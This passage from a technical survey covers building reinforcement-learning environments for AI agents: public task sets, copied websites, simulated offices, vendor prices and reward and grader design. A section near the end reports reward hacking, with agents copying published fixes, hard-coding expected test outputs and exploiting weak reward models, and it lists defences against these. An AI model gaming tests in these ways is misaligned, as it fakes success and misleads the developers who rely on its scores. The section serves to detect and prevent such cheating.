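| RST | 37,484 | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Tmax | 13,565 | 65.6% | 29.6% |

The choice of tasks changed scores by about 13 points on each benchmark. Ivison and colleagues' own set came first, but the standard errors on Terminal-Bench Lite are around two points, so its lead over the next few sets could be chance. They also chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark, which probably inflates all the trained models' scores a little.

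The order in the middle of the table is also unreliable. In an earlier comparison of seven sets, on the model card for Ai2's *Qwen 3.5 9B* trained on Endless Terminals, SWE-smith raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score by 5 points, compared with 11 in the later table. The team changed its harness and improved its sandboxes between the two comparisons. Tmax came first and TerminalTraj last in both.

Larger task sets did not reliably give better results. CLI-Gym, with 1,524 tasks, did about as well as SWE-smith, with 59,136. A run of 500 updates with eight tasks per update uses only 4,000 groups of rollouts, so it can't cover most of a very large set. A small team may do better to spend money checking a few thousand tasks than collecting more.

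Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of reinforcement learning tasks on a weaker model, a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that scored 15.1% before this training. Tasks from the best source, pymethods2test, raised its score to 21.7%. R2E-Gym gave 17.4%, and the other six sources gave between 14.1% and 16.2%. Nearly identical runs differed by up to 2.0 points, so only pymethods2test clearly improved the model, though R2E-Gym may have done so too.

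The winning tasks are also the simplest. Each task is to write one Python function that solves a programming-contest problem, with a description of about 200 words and a solution of about 20 lines. The model doesn't have to navigate a repository or edit several files, as it does in SWE-bench Verified, but training on these tasks still raised its score on that benchmark by 12 points.

Raoof and colleagues suggest several reasons. All the tasks run in the same software environment, so outdated dependencies don't break them, and they are much cheaper to prepare than tasks that each need their own image. They were also about the right difficulty, with an average reward close to 0.5, where GRPO-style updates are strongest. On another set of contest problems, the average reward only rose from 0.06 to 0.14, which suggests that the model failed most attempts.

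Moderate difficulty can't be the whole explanation. A model trained on a set of freelance jobs, which a language model helped to verify, started with an average reward of 0.54 and reached 0.73, but its benchmark average barely changed. It learned to finish sooner and made 8% fewer tool calls. The model trained on single functions became more persistent, making 31% more tool calls and writing twice as much reasoning. Raoof and colleagues think that medium-difficulty tasks rewarded this second model for trying harder. They also describe its new behaviour as more compact, which doesn't fit the increases in tool calls and reasoning.

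Later in the run, the agent became too persistent. The average reward fell from 0.51 to 0.14, and about 80% of rollouts ran out of time. The 21.7% comes from a checkpoint saved before the reward fell.

A task source that works well for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may work badly for reinforcement learning. When Raoof and colleagues ranked 95 sources for SFT, SWE-smith came first and pymethods2test came 85th, but SWE-smith gave no improvement in the reinforcement learning comparison. That may be because the starting model had already been trained on SWE-smith rollouts. Ivison and colleagues did get a large gain from SWE-smith with a newer model and a longer run. A group therefore can't just copy either ranking, but testing sources itself is expensive, since Raoof and colleagues' best run alone took about 1,100 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours.

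### Which public sets are usable

Most of the terminal sets in the table above ran as released. Ivison and colleagues used Apptainer, a container program that doesn't need administrator rights, and had to remove tasks from only two of the twelve sets made by others. They removed 510 of TerminalTraj's 5,648 tasks and 28 of CLI-Gym's 1,552, mostly because the images contained tools that were incompatible with their harness. Ai2 has released the Tmax tasks in both a general format and one for its own training code.

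Sets of repository tasks vary more:

| Set | Tasks described | What a group can use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSWE | 45,320 | All environments and graders |
| SWE-smith | 59,136 | All ran for Ivison and colleagues |
| SWE-rebench | 21,300 | 18,800 worked for Fu and colleagues |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,700 | One image per task; 7,200 tasks are in Python |
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 4,600 | 2,400 images from 10 repositories |
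| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | One image per task, from 11 repositories |
| Scale-SWE | 100,000 | 20,200 released |
| SWE-World | 16,600 | No container images |

Task totals can differ between papers. Sun and colleagues list 6,500 SWE-rebench tasks with containers, while Fu and colleagues count 21,300, so a group should check how many images it can download.

Some releases that look like task sets contain nothing to run. According to Ivison and colleagues, Nemotron-Terminal came without reinforcement learning environments, and Terminal-Universe released no data. Shen and colleagues' SERA data are recorded rollouts, so a group would have to add graders before using them for reinforcement learning.

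## Building web, office and tool-use environments

Anyone can download a public code repository, but the code behind an online shop or a mail service is private, so somebody has to write a copy. The copy has to keep state, so that an item put in the basket is still there at the checkout. It needs realistic data, because an agent learns little about searching from a shop with three products. It must also reset to the same starting point for every rollout, since GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Somebody also has to write a check for success, which can be a database query for a booking but has to be more complex for a memo.

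Training on the real site avoids the copying but brings other problems. *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents a set of 153 website copies, found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of live sites. In WebVoyager, another live-site benchmark, changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks out of date. A group also can't reset a live site, and it would be unwise to let a half-trained agent practise placing orders with a real account.

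### Copying one website

Volunteers and coding agents built each WebHarbor site together:

1. They chose the tasks first. Nobody can copy all of Amazon, so the tasks decide which pages, data and actions the copy needs. For most sites, volunteers listed the main functions, a language model proposed tasks, and the volunteers corrected them.
2. A coding agent explored the real site in a browser and recorded its pages, links, buttons and appearance.
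3. The agent wrote a web application with its own small database and added images from the site or similar public ones. The average copy has 37 pages, 1,320 images and 6,600 lines of code.
4. It filled the database with the items the tasks need and with near misses, so that the right answer isn't the only plausible one.
5. It tried each task through the visible pages, added whatever was missing, reset the site and tried again.
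6. A reviewer compared the copy with the original, carried out every task and sent the faults back to the agent. Reviewers also wrote the checks for success.

The finished copy resets in about seven seconds. Each site went through two or three reviews of one to two hours each, or two to six hours in total. At an assumed $50 an hour, reviewing costs $100 to $300 per site, excluding the time spent guiding the agents and the cost of running them. The whole project took 57 volunteers about five months.

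The reviews were needed because 13 of the 26 sites in a pilot had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match the descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions.

In *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026), one agent explores and builds each site and another checks the result in a separate session, with no people involved in the building. The recorded model calls cost $2.63 per site on average. That is a lower bound, since some calls had no recorded price, and it looks too low even for the calls it covers. The 84 sites used 11.2 billion input tokens, so the total recorded cost is about 2 cents per million input tokens, which is very low for a frontier model even if 95% of the input was repeated text billed at a discount. Even if the true cost per site were many times higher, it would still be small compared with the cost of a few hours of a developer's time.

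Of 85 attempted sites, 59 passed, 6 failed, 15 blocked the agent, and 5 had no report. The separate checker was useful because the builder approved its own work in 219 of 229 recorded cases, while the checker found faults in 39.

On five sites that both projects copied, the automatic copies looked more like the originals than WebHarbor's did, but they passed 19 of 30 function tests, compared with 23 for WebHarbor. Function matters more than appearance for training an agent, because a button that does nothing can make a task impossible.

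### Whether training on copies works

*WebHarbor* also reports a reinforcement learning run on the copies. The run started from a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, and used the same algorithm and harness as OpenWebRL, an earlier project that trained the same model on live sites.

| Test | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two live-site benchmarks, graded by a language model | 53.6% | 70.6% | 75.8% |
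| WebArena (226 tasks), checked by a program | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebHarbor's 306 test tasks, checked by a program | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |
| The same 306 tasks, graded by a language model | 35.5% | 25.7% | 41.5% |

The copies were at least as good for training as the live sites. It is less clear how much the model improved, because it gained 22 points on the live-site benchmarks but less than three on the tests that a program checked. The training reward came from a language model that judged the final answer, so the agent may partly have learned to give answers that such a judge accepts. The kind of task may matter too, since most tasks in the live benchmarks are requests for information. The live-site scores of the two comparison models also come from the earlier project, and the sites may have changed since.

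Xie and colleagues tested their copies only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training on 5,856 rollouts raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on a corrected version of WebArena from 16.4% to 29.7%. Its score on the information-finding tasks fell from 20.8% to 12.0%, mostly because its answers were in the wrong format.

A group can download WebHarbor's sites and tasks, and several smaller sets of copied or invented sites, but their legal status is less clear. Both projects warn that the designs, images and trademarks may belong to the original companies, and Xie and colleagues add that public access to a page doesn't give anyone permission to redistribute it.

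### Simulating an office

In an office environment, the data in the separate programs must also be consistent. If an email mentions an invoice, the files must contain that invoice, with the same amount.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, worked with a simulated computer that others had built for a benchmark called MyPCBench. It belongs to one fictional person and holds 17 application databases with 201 tables, plus 48 documents. MyPCBench came with 184 tasks, most of them fairly short. Hu and colleagues used them to make longer ones:

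1. A language model rewrote each task as a chain of operations, such as finding a record, comparing two values or creating an event, and listed the data that each operation reads or changes.
2. A program carried out the chain on a fresh copy of the computer and recorded the correct value at every step. Only 135 of the 184 tasks survived, mainly because many chains didn't fit the actual databases.
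3. The program joined tasks where the result of one could replace a fact stated in the next, so the agent has to find something that the instruction used to give away.
4. It put wrong values into the joined tasks and kept those whose checks caught at least half of them.

This produced 477 tasks. A typical one combines three of the original tasks and takes an efficient agent 85 to 150 actions. The model calls used to write the tasks cost $284, or 60 cents per task, but the cost was this low only because the computer and the original tasks already existed.

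A simulated company needs the same consistency across many people. Its builder could write one set of facts about staff, clients, projects and dates, and generate everyone's files, mail and chat from it. Copies of the mail, chat and document programs would run on that data, with access rights for each employee. A reset would have to restore all the programs to the same moment.

Suppose an agent has to tell a client when a late order will arrive. The order number is in a spreadsheet, the delivery date is in a supplier's email, and a colleague has corrected the date in a chat message. A database query can check that the agent sent one email to the right person. A program can probably find the date in the text, but a person or another model has to judge whether the email explains the delay properly.

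*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes vendors that sell copies of products such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. Customers can combine these copies so that, for example, a chat message changes the request while the agent is halfway through a job.

### What environments and tasks sell for

Most of the public figures on prices come from Kourabi and Patel or from Barber and Denain's interviews.

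| Item | Reported price | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, without a named source |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000, rarely | One founder |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the normal price | Two founders, independently |
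| A contract | $300,000 to $500,000, or often over $1 million per quarter | One researcher and one founder |

These prices come from people's accounts of the market, not from invoices. Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and got written answers from nine more. Some of them sell environments and benefit if buyers think high prices are normal. Barber and Denain also took the $20,000 figure from SemiAnalysis, so the two sources don't independently confirm it. The prices date from around the start of 2026, before the two website projects described above, and coding agents may have made copies cheaper since then.

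According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies, which it can reuse for later models. Most vendors had fewer than 20 employees and served one to three customers. A small group might find it hard to buy from them at all, but it would have little reason to pay for exclusive rights.

One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, so the tasks may cost more than the copy. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 product adds $1,500. The tasks would cost another $200 to $2,000 each, or $40,000 to $400,000 in total. At $20,000 per site and the same price per task, the 123 sites and 2,288 tasks in WebHarbor's training set would cost between $2.9 million and $7.0 million. WebHarbor's set is free, so a group should try it before asking for a quotation, although commercial environments may be better.

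A purchased copy may not work. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Their interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check, and that some may hand the work to a language model. Vendors can have a second person solve a task without seeing the answer, which at least shows that the task can be solved.

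Buyers have few standard measures for judging environments. In a survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found established ways to check whether an environment is correct, but much less work on checking whether it is realistic, varied or complex enough.

### Generated tools

Many agents send a command such as "cancel this order" to a tool and get text back. They don't need a screen, so a short program can serve as the environment.

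In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn an existing collection of tool descriptions into 422 environments of this kind, with about 4,438 tools. For each set of tools, the model tidied the descriptions, invented a small database and wrote functions to read and change it. The team kept the environments that passed automatically generated tests. To make a task, a program chose a series of tools in which later calls use earlier results, and the model turned the series into a user's requests.

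Training Qwen3-8B on these tasks with plain GRPO raised its scores on three outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 28.9% to 35.3% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from 27.9% to 30.1% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and from 46.5% to 56.7% on the agent tasks of ACEBench. A version of the algorithm that rewards each turn separately scored higher on all three, with 37.5%, 32.4% and 61.7% respectively.

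The number of environments mattered. A model trained with the better algorithm on 100 environments instead of 422 scored 27.3% on τ²-Bench, no higher than the untrained model.

These environments have two weaknesses. The tests show that the functions run, but not that they behave like those of a real airline or bank. The grader also rewards a turn only if the agent made all the calls in the reference solution, so an agent that finds another valid route gets no reward. An agent that makes the right calls and then a harmful extra one can still get the full reward.

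### Problems with known solutions

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids reference solutions of this kind by starting from mathematical problems that a program can already solve. In one example, the agent runs a hardware warehouse for six days. It must decide how many units of three products to order, and each day's truck holds six units. The forecasts may be wrong, and the agent must use a tool to find the true demand.

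Before any of this existed as a task, a solver had calculated the highest possible profit, 45.01, and the profit from a simple default strategy, 22.74. A language model then wrote the story, the database and at least ten tools around the problem. The score is

score = (agent's profit − default profit) / (highest profit − default profit),

limited to between 0 and 1. A profit of 33.88 would therefore score 0.5. Grading is simple arithmetic and needs no judging model.

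The team made 3,300 environments at an estimated 1 to 3 cents each, or $33 to $99 for the whole set. The estimate uses the lowest public prices for model calls and leaves out the work of preparing the solvers, which can be reused for new problems of the same type.

The training run used 34,816 rollouts over 34 weight updates. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average score on five types of generated problem rose from 0.20 to 0.82. The untrained model already scored 0.96 when given the same problems in writing with all the numbers, so it mostly learned how to act on them step by step.

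The gains elsewhere were less even. On a selection of BFCL tests, the average score rose from 61.3% to 64.1%, and on a travel-planning benchmark plan quality rose from 0.70 to 0.79. In a simulation of a year in online retail, the trained model finished with 3.4 times as much money. That result comes from only five runs per model, on a benchmark by some of the same researchers. The model had also practised managing stock, one of the skills the simulation uses. A group that wants a better planner could start with these environments, but they won't teach an agent to navigate a mail program or handle a vague request.

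### Synthetic office tasks

Much office work has no single correct answer. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model, which the company sells, trained by reinforcement learning on generated tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, such as writing a memo or a chronology for a court case. A judging model grades each result against a rubric, a list of separate criteria.

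The company considered two other sources of tasks. Records of real users are realistic, but users often leave out details of what they want. Someone who asks for the ten largest medical technology companies may mean the largest by revenue, and a grader based on that conversation would mark down an agent that ranked them by market value. A team would also have to rebuild the user's files as they were at the time. Tasks written by experts avoid the ambiguity, but the company found them too expensive to produce in large numbers.

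Training raised the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash's average score on six office benchmarks by 4.1 points and cut the number of tokens it generated by 6.5%. The gain is modest, but the model was already strong, and the method doesn't need an expert to write each task. Paper Instruments gives a cost of $0.13 per task for running the finished model, not for creating a training task.

### Language models as users and worlds

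A language model can also play part of the environment during training, and the easiest part for it to play is the user. In *ToolVerse*, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the agent's questions and made the next request. The same model played the user in the τ²-Bench and ACEBench tests, so the agent may have learned the habits of one simulated user, and some of the gain might disappear with real users. A group could check this by testing with a different model as the user.

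Having a model simulate the whole environment is riskier. It avoids the work of writing an application, but the facts are stored only in the text of the conversation. A simulated bank might confirm a payment but show the old balance thirty steps later. Zhou and colleagues chose code and databases because simulated environments tend to produce made-up details and contradictions and fail to track changes. Sun and colleagues' simulated code execution was also often wrong. On long tasks, it is safer to keep the facts in a database and use the model only for conversation.

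### What it cost to train a desktop agent

Hu and colleagues published detailed costs for training an agent on the simulated computer, though they used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Their method, ReRail, takes rollouts where an agent made a mistake and has a model continue from that point until it has repaired the damage and finished the task. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 of these recoveries.

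| Item | API cost | GPU-hours (AMD MI308X) | Sandbox-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running six agents on the original tasks | $2,316 | 3,600 | 1,161 |
| Running agents from states that contain a mistake | $533 | 4,570 | 889 |
| Judging rollouts | $8,640 | – | – |
| Writing the longer tasks | $284 | – | – |
| Recoveries by a stronger model | $4,720 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning (64 GPUs for 18 hours) | – | 1,152 | – |
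| Total | $16,493 | 9,322 | 2,050 |

Fine-tuning took only 12% of the listed GPU time. Agent testing took the rest, partly because each local model wastefully used eight GPUs to run one rollout at a time. The totals leave out pay for the ten annotators, who each received $100 for every batch they labelled.

A larger omission is the GPU time used to produce the recoveries. The stronger model made 3,350 attempts, so the base model must have produced at least 5,227 of the examples. At the 10.1 minutes per rollout that Hu and colleagues measured in similar tests, one attempt at each of those examples would take about 7,000 GPU-hours on the same setup, six times as much as the fine-tuning. The actual total was probably higher, since the base model could fail up to 24 times before the stronger one took over.

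The trained model solved 24.5% of MyPCBench tasks at least once in three attempts, up from 9.2%. On Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites, its score rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. Training on the same amount of data from ordinary successful rollouts gave 13.8% and 28.4%, so the recoveries were better training data.

The cost of judging may be the most useful number for a group planning reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues paid about $120 to judge 184 rollouts, or 65 cents each, because the judge reread the agent's actions and screenshots for every criterion. At that rate, grading as many rollouts as Shen, Fan and colleagues used would cost about $22,700, more than the entire API bill in the table. Checking results with a database query would cost almost nothing, so it is worth choosing, wherever possible, desktop tasks that a program can check.

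## Designing the reward and testing the grader

Training raises the grader's score, whether or not that score reflects how well the agent does the job. A team can compute the score by testing the final state, checking for an exact match with a stored answer, using a model as a judge, or scoring separate steps. Many graders combine these methods.

| Reward | Example | Cost per rollout | What it can miss | When it suits |
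|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the final state | Running a repository's tests on a patch, or looking up a booking in a database | 0.4 to 6 cents for tests, almost nothing for a query | Faults that no test covers | Code, bookings, records |
| Exact-match answer | Comparing a reported price with the stored one | Almost nothing | Right answers in another form, lucky guesses | Questions with one short answer |
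| Judging model with a rubric | Grading a legal memo against ten criteria | Under 1 cent for a short answer, 65 cents for a desktop rollout | Plausible errors, padding | Open-ended work |
| Scores for steps | Scoring the plan, the search and the answer separately | Almost nothing if it reuses other rollouts, otherwise a judging fee | Steps that look useful but aren't | Long rollouts with some successes |

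### Tests and exact answers

Running tests adds to the sandbox bill. *slime coding_agent_rl* (2026), a practitioner's notes on the official coding example for the training framework slime, describes a grader that runs for up to 600 seconds in its own sandbox. At about 33 cents an hour for four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, each run costs at most 5.5 cents. The 41 to 180 seconds that *Dockerless* measured would cost 0.4 to 1.7 cents.

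A test suite gives every passing patch the same reward, even if the patch is poor engineering. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions usually pass, but some make better design decisions than others.

Exact matching is cheaper but easily rejects correct answers. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question whose stored answer is "Sep 15th, 1510". Exact matching would reject "15 September 1510". When they tested their agents, they had a language model decide whether two answers meant the same thing.

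Rules for grading tasks in desktop programs have similar problems. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong judging model and the benchmark's rules disagreed on 71 of about 1,000 rollouts. People who rechecked those cases without knowing which verdict came from which source agreed with the model more often than with the rules.

### Judging models

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a judge model to score each answer against a rubric. Judging 6,400 answers of up to 1,024 tokens cost $0.99 with GPT-4o-mini, $3.47 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and $18.42 with GPT-4o.

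The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. With the same rubrics, models trained with five different judges scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 25.7% before training. GPT-4o-mini gave the 33.9%, and the more expensive GPT-4o, tested separately, did no better, at 33.5%. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark. When a model from another family regraded the answers, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini fell to 30.8%, while the score of the one trained with DeepSeek hardly changed. A group should therefore evaluate its agent with a different judge from the one that supplied the reward.

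Judges can also encourage padding. With one judge, the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 97%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rose to 43%. A length penalty cut that share to 0.2% without lowering the benchmark score.

The best result, 36.4%, came from using GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek together for $4.46. Liu and colleagues gave more weight to the more confident judge and ignored answers on which the two strongly disagreed. One such answer contradicted an explicit item in the rubric, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Simply averaging two judges' scores did not beat using the better judge alone. These were short answers from a small model, so the gain may not carry over to long agent rollouts.

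Judging desktop work is harder because the evidence may be in one screenshot out of a hundred. Wan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as they received more screenshots at once. Their 9-billion-parameter judge instead reads a text summary of the rollout and opens one screenshot at a time. When they used it to train two agents on three groups of desktop tasks, success on test tasks averaged 3.3 points higher than with the benchmark's own rules as the reward, with a standard error of 1.15 points. However, for one of the agents, training with two other judging systems gave results about five points worse than training with the rules. Each group had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so the result needs repeating on a larger set.

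Even this judge makes many mistakes on difficult cases. On a benchmark of rollouts with unclear outcomes, 31% of those it approved had failed according to the human labels, compared with 20% of those a human expert approved.

The rubric needs as much care as the judge. Paper Instruments, which sells a model trained this way, gives the example of a note to a company's board. A criterion that requires the phrase "sole forecast basis" rejects good notes that use other words, while the criterion "provides a useful forecast update" accepts notes that leave out half the decision. Paper Instruments' better version names what the board can approve now and what still needs a lawyer's clearance. Each criterion covers one point, which the judge marks as met or unmet.

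### Credit over a long rollout

GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, so it needs many rollouts to separate useful actions from useless ones. Suppose that running the tests before submitting raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. A team would need about 150 rollouts with this action and 150 without it for the difference in success rate to be twice its standard error. GRPO doesn't make this comparison explicitly, but the same noise affects its updates.

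Several methods try to get more information from the same rollouts. GiGPO finds states that several attempts at a task share and compares what the model did next. This needs no extra rollouts, but *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the comparisons are unreliable when few attempts share a state.

Self-Credit uses the model's own notes. During a long search, the model replaces its history with a summary and cites the earlier turns that mattered. The trainer then multiplies the rollout's advantage by a weight for each turn:

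advantage of turn t = wₜ × advantage of the rollout

In a successful rollout, a cited turn gets a higher weight. The weight is highest if similar turns are cited in other successful rollouts and in no failed ones. If a similar turn is also cited in a failed rollout, the extra weight is removed. In a failed rollout, turns cited only in failed rollouts can get a larger penalty.

Yin and colleagues compared these methods on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, and on GAIA, a set of research tasks:

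| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B | GAIA, Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 3.6% | 23.4% |
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% | 34.3% |
| GiGPO | 38.2% | 26.1% | 13.3% |
| Summaries, with equal credit for all turns | 36.9% | 32.1% | 27.2% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% | 39.2% |

Self-Credit scored about 13 points higher than plain GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus and 5 points higher on GAIA. Some of the BrowseComp-Plus gain came from the summaries, which alone added about 4 points. That test had only 83 questions, though each trained result is an average of three runs. GiGPO helped the larger Qwen model but made the Gemma model worse on GAIA than it had been before training.

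Scores improved with Self-Credit, but the 32B model took 39 turns per question, compared with 13 after GRPO, so each rollout probably cost more. Because the method only multiplies the usual advantage, it also gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout fails.

Another approach restores the network that GRPO omits, a critic that predicts the final reward from any point in a rollout. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after a command, that command gets credit for the increase. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on a 4-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The critic-based method scored 6.0 points below GRPO after 100 training steps and 1.4 points above it after 500. The critic's early predictions were worse than always guessing the average, so a team that can afford only a short run would do better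 with GRPO. Bai and colleagues reduced the early gap by using group comparisons until the critic became accurate.

When only a judge can grade the work, the judge can score each stage separately. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) divided research rollouts into planning, research, review and answer. Each stage's reward combines its own score with a weighted share of the later scores, so a plan also gets credit for the research it made possible. In a controlled comparison, this improved the average result over judging only the answer. It needed few extra calls, because one call scored all four stages of a rollout and one more per question wrote the criteria.

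An outside group can reasonably start with plain GRPO and try turn-level credit if some attempts succeed but the model improves slowly. The gains from turn-level credit are promising, but they vary too much between models and tasks to include in a budget.

### Setting the difficulty

If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of G independent attempts contains at least one success with probability

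1 − (1 − p)^G

At a 2% pass rate, a group of eight gives 1 − 0.98⁸ = 14.9%:

| Rollouts per group | Chance of at least one success | Average successes per group | Rollouts spent per group with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.9% | 0.16 | 54 |
| 16 | 27.6% | 0.32 | 58 |
| 64 | 72.6% | 1.28 | 88 |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but each success still takes 50 rollouts on average. Their advantage is that the team doesn't have to keep returning to the same task.

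The cost estimate in *slime coding_agent_rl* comes to about $1.10 per rollout for GPUs and sandboxes. At that rate, getting one group of eight rollouts with at least one success and one failure costs an average of about $60 for a task with a 2% pass rate and $9 for one with a 50% pass rate.

Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended a mix of tasks, some with a pass rate of 0%, some 5% and some 30%. Some interviewees replace a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight attempts still contain both successes and failures, compared with 57% at a pass rate of 90%. The reason for replacing tasks at 70% must therefore be that the model learns more from harder ones. Pass rates change as the model improves, so a team has to keep measuring them during training.

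If the success rate on a task stays at 0%, a person should check that the task can be solved. A grader can also be too strict for a weak model. In Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026), a judge compared each of the model's paintings with ones the author had rated by hand. Half of those came from the weaker of two tiers, so that the model could sometimes win even at the start of training.

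### Reward without the work

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task. In software training, the easiest way to do this is often to find the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on an agentic model, describes agents that obtained the published fix for a bug and built their patch from it. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention models that searched online for a solution or looked at later versions of the code in the same repository.

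A model can also write code that passes the tests without following the instruction, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on coding environments that allowed cheating, then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instruction, so that it could pass only by cheating. Earlier training meant to give the model a good character did not prevent the cheating.

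An agent can also learn to exploit a model that grades its work. Sun and colleagues found that their agent learned to submit invalid patches that a weak reward model accepted.

Sometimes the model does what the grader rewards, but the grader measures the wrong thing. OpenEnv, an open-source library for building environments, includes an example in which a model draws a pelican riding a bicycle by writing the coordinates of the shapes. Hugging Face's *Pelican SVG Environment* describes a grader with three parts. A filter rejects cheats such as an embedded photograph or a text label. A geometry program checks for features such as two similar wheels, something connecting them and a rider of reasonable size. A vision model then judges whether the picture shows the right animal and vehicle.

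Hugging Face trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with the vision judge switched off. The average structure score rose from 0.374 to 0.619 in one run and 0.643 in the other, but the drawings were still wrong. The judge's score rose only from 0.005 to 0.008 and 0.014, and the judge found no pelican riding a bicycle in the 48 drawings from before and after one run. A drawing could get a perfect structure score with just two equal circles, a bar between them and any blob on top.

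Adding the judge to the reward didn't help. The judge had scored only two of the untrained model's 24 drawings above zero, so most groups gave the model no differences to learn from. Adding it also took weight away from the structure score, which ended no higher than before training. Hugging Face recommends measuring how often a judged reward is above zero before paying for a run.

The usual defences each stop only some kinds of cheating:

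- Grading in a second clean sandbox. The grader described in *slime coding_agent_rl* copies only the agent's patch into a new sandbox and runs the tests there. Altered test programs or leftover processes in the first sandbox then have no effect, but a copied solution still passes.
- Hidden tests. The agent can't write code for particular test inputs if it never sees them. It may still guess them, and weak tests stay weak when hidden.
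- Removing the answers. The team deletes later versions of the code and blocks or restricts the network.
- Attacking the grader before training. Someone submits empty, wrong and deliberately dishonest solutions to see which ones pass. Screening of this kind for *MiMo-V2.6* uncovered many ways to cheat that its developers hadn't seen during training and that their clean-up of the environments had missed.
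- Reading rollouts. For *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), researchers restricted the agents' permissions in both the harness and the sandbox, and still studied the record of each run for signs of cheating.

Low-scoring rollouts are worth reading, as well as suspiciously good ones. In the pelican environment, the geometry program ignored wheels that a model had defined once and placed twice. Fixing this raised one drawing's structure score from 0.333 to 1.000. The fault didn't show in the averages but was obvious once someone looked at the drawings.

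Technical failures can also be scored as bad work. In the watercolour project, a timeout or an unavailable judge at first counted as a score of zero, which affected about 1.5% of all rollouts and 5.2% in the worst run. Hugging Face now leaves those rollouts out of the update. Scoring them on the remaining checks would be risky, because the model could then raise its score by making the judge fail.

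### What a sound grader costs

A run of 100 updates with 64 rollouts each needs 6,400 grades. The fees depend mostly on how much the grader has to read:

| Grader | Fee for 6,400 rollouts |
|---|---|
| Exact match or database query | Almost nothing |
| Tests in a second sandbox | $24 to $106, or $353 at ten minutes each |
| Judge, short answers | $1 to $18 |
| Judge, text rollouts of 50,000 tokens | Roughly $50 to $920 |
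| Judge, desktop rollouts with screenshots | About $4,200 |

The estimate for long text rollouts multiplies Liu and colleagues' fees by 50, assuming that the cost grows with length. Judging only the finished document would be much cheaper. The desktop figure uses the 65 cents per rollout that Hu and colleagues paid. Judging each criterion in a separate call costs more, 1.6 to 2.4 times as much in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

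A group can run its own judge instead, but then it pays for idle time. The watercolour project kept an Nvidia A100 running for one of its scoring models throughout a 34-hour run of 880 rollouts, or 2.3 minutes of GPU time per rollout. The A100 was idle for most of that time while another machine drew the pictures. Hugging Face, which rents out this hardware, warns that a scoring model can cost more than the training if nobody switches it off.

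Labour will usually cost more than these fees. For 1,000 tasks that a program can grade, a small team might spend 40 hours writing the grader and trying to cheat it, 25 hours checking 100 tasks, and 20 hours reading 200 rollouts during training. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $8,500. Rubrics take longer, and if an expert spent an hour writing each one, 1,000 would cost $100,000. If a language model wrote them and an expert spent ten minutes correcting each, they would cost about $17,000.

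These hours are guesses, because the published accounts rarely record them. Barber and Denain quote a founder who says that a grader takes "many many iterations" but gives no number. *How to turn a game into an RL environment*, which describes building an environment for the geography game GeoGuessr, reports that most of the initial choices about rewards and tools were wrong. Hugging Face's list of costs for the watercolour project gives the time spent rating its 178 reference paintings only as "your own hours". It would be even more useful to know how often a grader accepts bad work or rejects good work before and after a given amount of checking, because a team could then tell when to stop checking.

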